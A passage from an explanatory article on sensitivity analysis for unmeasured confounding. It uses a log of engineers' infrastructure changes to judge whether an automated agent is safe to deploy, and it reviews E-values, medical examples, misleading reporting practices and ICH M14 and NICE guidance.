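> The claim is that applying every change of this type at once would cause outages in under 5% of cases. The log covers 10,000 such changes. Engineers applied 4,000 at once, and 80 of those (2%) caused outages. They held the other 6,000 for review, for unrecorded reasons. The company assumes those reasons changed the odds of applying any change at once by at most a factor of Λ. The worst-case risk is 2% at a Λ of 1, 3.2% at 2, 4.4% at 3 and 5.6% at 4. Allowing for sampling error raises these figures to 2.4%, 3.8%, 5.2% and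 6.6%. The claim holds up to a Λ of 3.5, or 2.9 with sampling error. The strongest influence recorded in the wider log changed the odds 2.5-fold, and engineers' estimates imply a Λ between 1.6 and 4.9. Before anyone calculated a bound, the head of operations set the limit at 5% and Λ at 4. The worst-case risk at that Λ exceeds the limit, so the log does not support the claim.

Someone else might have chosen a Λ of 2 and approved the agent, so the report shows the whole range and records who chose 4 and when.

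A good report of a safety margin also explains in words what Λ limits, because the same data can look robust under one sensitivity model and fragile under another. *Assessing Sensitivity to Unconfoundedness* (2020) reanalyses non-randomised data on a job-training programme. If hidden factors could shift people's chance of training by more than 3.7 percentage points, the data could no longer rule out a negative average effect. In 2003 the economist Guido Imbens, using a model with stronger assumptions, had found the same data relatively robust.

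### Checking the number

A reader can recompute the 3.5 from the counts in the report:

$$\frac{0.05 \times 10{,}000 - 80}{6{,}000 \times 0.02} = \frac{420}{120} = 3.5.$$

The top line is the number of failures the limit allows among held changes. The bottom line is the number expected if held changes were no riskier than applied ones. This shortcut works when the harm is rare and the cases are alike in everything recorded.

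Zhang and Small's check uses the confidence limit nearest to no effect, so it works for the many published studies that give only an estimate and a confidence interval. In a 1987 study, women who consumed a moderate amount of caffeine while pregnant were 2.3 times as likely to have a low-birth-weight baby, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.2. Hidden factors that raised the risk just 1.1-fold would have been enough to make the evidence inconclusive. Cocaine use, which the study did not measure, might have done so. In a later trial, researchers randomly assigned pregnant coffee drinkers to switch to decaffeinated coffee or carry on as before, and found no effect on birth weight.

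A large study of smoking and lung cancer deaths passes the same check easily, with a ratio of 9.17 and a lower limit of 5.04. Geneticists have since found variants that affect both smoking and lung cancer, much as Fisher suspected. But among people who smoke the same amount, carrying two copies of such a variant raises the odds of lung cancer only about 1.7-fold, far too little to explain the association.

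### Signs of a misleading report

If a team picked Λ to fit the result, it will probably be just below the breakdown value, and the table of results may stop there. Readers should ask for a dated record showing that the choice came before the calculation.

Costa (2026), in *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis*, notes that a threshold like the breakdown value measures how strong a confounder would have to be, not how likely one that strong is. Some reports nevertheless treat the breakdown value as a probability of safety. To get a probability, the analyst must supply a prior. Costa uses half of a bell curve for the logarithm of the strength and tries widths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If we use the same curve for Λ in the database, the chance that Λ exceeds 3.5 is 1.2% at a width of 0.5 and 21% at a width of 1. We cannot determine the right width from the log, so calling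 the agent "99% safe" without stating a prior hides the main assumption.

Costa's own probabilities also look too low. The model divides the observed risk ratio by the hidden distortion to get the true ratio, so a distortion as large as the observed ratio would fully explain the association. Costa instead sets the threshold at the E-value, which is larger. The most robust of the 11 associations has an E-value of 4.25, which corresponds to a risk ratio of about 2.4. Costa puts the probability that confounding is strong enough to explain it at about 0.4%, but under the same prior, a distortion of at least 2.4 has a probability of about 8% even before considering the data.

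Other researchers use a fixed cut-off. *State Trends of Cannabis Liberalization as a Causal Driver*, a study of testicular cancer in the United States, treats an E-value of 1.25 as the usual minimum for a possibly causal relationship. A risk ratio of 1.04 is enough to reach that minimum. VanderWeele and Mathur say they and their colleagues have never set such a cut-off.

A single overall figure can hide a risky subgroup. Suppose the company starts recording which tables each change touches and finds that 1,000 of the 10,000 changes touched payments tables. Engineers had applied 200 of those immediately, with 6 outages. The overall breakdown value is still about 3.4, but for payments changes alone it is 1.8. With so few outages, sampling error alone could hide a payments risk above 5%. A reader should therefore look for results by type of change, with the number of applied changes behind each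 result.

People who oppose the agent can mislead too, for example by quoting only the 60.8% worst case with no limit on Λ, when the same log is also consistent with 0.8%. A high upper bound means only that the log cannot rule out danger. A report warrants caution if it omits the lower bound or does not say whether its bounds are sharp. A loose method can raise the worst case at Λ = 2 from 3.2% to 4.5%.

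The most common omission may be sampling error. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) gives an example from cancer treatment. Hidden confounding would have to be about as strong as three typical recorded factors together to reduce the estimated effect at one year to zero, but one hidden factor as strong as the patient's age would be enough to make the effect statistically insignificant. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025), which describes work at the travel company Booking.com, accounts for sampling error by using a version of the robustness value defined as the smallest strength of confounding at which the confidence limits, not just the estimate, reach a value the analyst cares about.

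*Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists and advanced liver outcomes in type 2 diabetes* shows how to report E-values for both the estimate and its confidence limit. The drugs were associated with a 15% lower rate of serious liver disease, which gives an E-value of 1.63. The E-value for the confidence limit is only about 1.16, and the paper warns against taking either figure as evidence of causality.

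### Threats the margin leaves out

Even a carefully reported Λ covers only hidden reasons behind the engineers' choices. The log can be misleading in other ways, and the company has to watch for those after launch.

The worst case can rise if conditions change. If traffic grew and doubled every outage rate, the worst case at a Λ of 2 would rise from 3.2% to 6.4%. *Methods for real-world studies of comparative effects*, guidance from NICE, the body that assesses health technologies in the UK, points out that claims about absolute risk are especially vulnerable to such changes. A comparison between two treatments carries over to new patients unless something has changed that affects one treatment more than the other, whereas an absolute risk can shift with anything that affects the outcome. To detect such a shift, the company could keep sending a random tenth of changes to review. If outages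 become more common both with and without review, conditions have probably changed. If the rate is high only without review, the engineers' selection was probably stronger than the company assumed.

The log may also omit some of the harm. Suppose monitoring detects only half of all outages, whether or not a change went through review. The true rates are then 4% and 8%. NICE notes that this kind of error does not change a risk ratio if there are no false alarms, so claim B, that the agent does no worse than the engineers, keeps its breakdown value of 2. The breakdown value for claim A, that the risk is below 5%, drops from 3.5 to 1.4. The company can look for missed outages by investigating a random sample of the applied changes that the log lists as harmless. If half of all outages were missing from the log, a sample of 150 would include at least one missed outage about 95% of the time.

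Two changes that are safe separately may cause an outage together, especially if the agent works much faster than the engineers did. Counting the outages caused by each change could miss this, because staff may blame whichever change came last. The company could instead have the agent work quickly on some days and slowly on others, chosen at random. More outages per change on the fast days would show that changes interfere with one another.

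The hardest threat to monitor is an action that nobody has tried. If the agent proposes a type of change that is not in the log, a program can send it to a person for review. But the program cannot identify a dangerous kind of change that engineers recognised by some unrecorded sign and always held. Monitoring would detect that danger only after the agent had applied such a change. A small trial may miss it too. If one held change in 1,000 would destroy data, a random trial of 42 held changes would include no such change 96% of the time. Engineers can help by listing the changes they would never apply without review, and the company can limit the damage by making sure it can undo whatever the agent does.

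Several of these problems can occur at once. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) lists two tasks as open problems, analyzing several kinds of bias together and judging how plausible a troubling amount of confounding is.

### How researchers use these analyses

Medical researchers often run sensitivity analyses but seldom let them affect their conclusions. *Evaluating the agreement between sensitivity and primary analyses in observational studies* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers 256 studies of drug effects from 2018 to 2020. Of these, 152 included sensitivity analyses and 131 reported the results clearly. In 71 of the 131, at least one result differed significantly from the main one, and the average difference in effect size was 24%. Only nine of those 71 studies discussed what the difference might mean. Nearly all the conflicting results came from changing a definition, the study design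 or the statistical model, so they are weak evidence of how researchers handle hidden confounding.

Ren, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Implementation of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, reviewed 237 studies from highly ranked journals that used existing data to imitate a trial. Although 78% ran some kind of sensitivity analysis, only 31% used a statistical method to assess unmeasured confounding. Only 17% had registered a protocol, so for most of the others readers cannot easily check what the researchers decided beforehand.

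The figure is far lower for trials that compare treated patients with patients from outside the trial, where confounding is an obvious concern. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *Design, Conduct, and Analysis of Externally Controlled Trials* that only 2 of 180 such trials used *quantitative bias analysis*, meaning methods that calculate how much a bias could change a result.

Researchers who report an E-value often fail to interpret it. In a survey by Blum and colleagues, only 19 of 87 papers compared their E-values with the strength of confounders expected in their field. The median E-value was 1.88 where researchers thought confounding probably affected the result and 1.82 where they thought it did not, so they can hardly have based that judgment on the E-value. VanderWeele and Mathur add that 33 of the 87 papers gave no E-value for the confidence limit. They suspect that researchers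 tend to report E-values only when the values are large, and they expect this to continue until journals require some form of sensitivity analysis. Researchers who skip the calculation are no more careful. Of 69 comparable papers without E-values that Blum and colleagues examined, 52 did not mention unmeasured confounding.

### What official guidance asks for

The International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together medicines regulators and drug companies, endorsed a shared document on this subject in September 2025. The US regulator, the FDA, published it in March 2026 as *M14 General Principles on Planning, Designing, Analyzing, and Reporting of Non-interventional Studies* (2026). It covers safety studies of medicines already on the market, and according to the Federal Register notice (2026), its recommendations also apply to effectiveness studies. The trade publication The Evidence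 Base reports that the final version has more on quantitative bias analysis than the 2024 draft.

M14 recommends that researchers specify sensitivity analyses in advance, give a reason for each one and document any departure from the plan. If they adjust an estimate for bias, they should give a confidence interval for the adjusted figure. M14 covers confounding and some of the threats that Λ leaves out, namely misclassified data and selection bias. Its recommendations are not legally binding. Its section on sensitivity analysis does not recommend a particular measure of hidden confounding or specify how much is plausible.

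NICE's guidance is closer to the database report. NICE tells developers to decide on a plausible level of bias before they calculate how much bias would change the result, and lets them measure that change against the decision threshold instead of zero effect. Walker reports in *NICE updates real-world evidence framework to include new guidance on unstructured data* that the wider framework was last updated in September 2025.

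NICE's worked example compares two lung cancer drugs, using trial patients for one and US health records for the other. To explain away the survival difference, a hidden confounder would have needed a relative risk of 2.2, well above that of any recorded confounder. But 47% of the patients from the health records had no score for how well they could carry out daily activities. The researchers therefore ran a separate analysis that assumed the missing scores were worse than the recorded data suggested. They argued that no plausible assumption about the missing scores could explain the survival difference.

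Some reporting standards are much less demanding. Under the relevant item in STROBE, a checklist for observational studies, researchers need only describe any sensitivity analyses they did, according to the EQUATOR Network's *12e. Statistical methods*. A study with no such analysis can therefore satisfy the item.

M14 and the NICE guidance are about medical evidence, not automated decisions, and M14 explicitly leaves out AI because the field is still changing. But a company could apply the same rules to its own agents, for instance by withholding the outage data until developers have submitted the claim, the limit and the chosen Λ.
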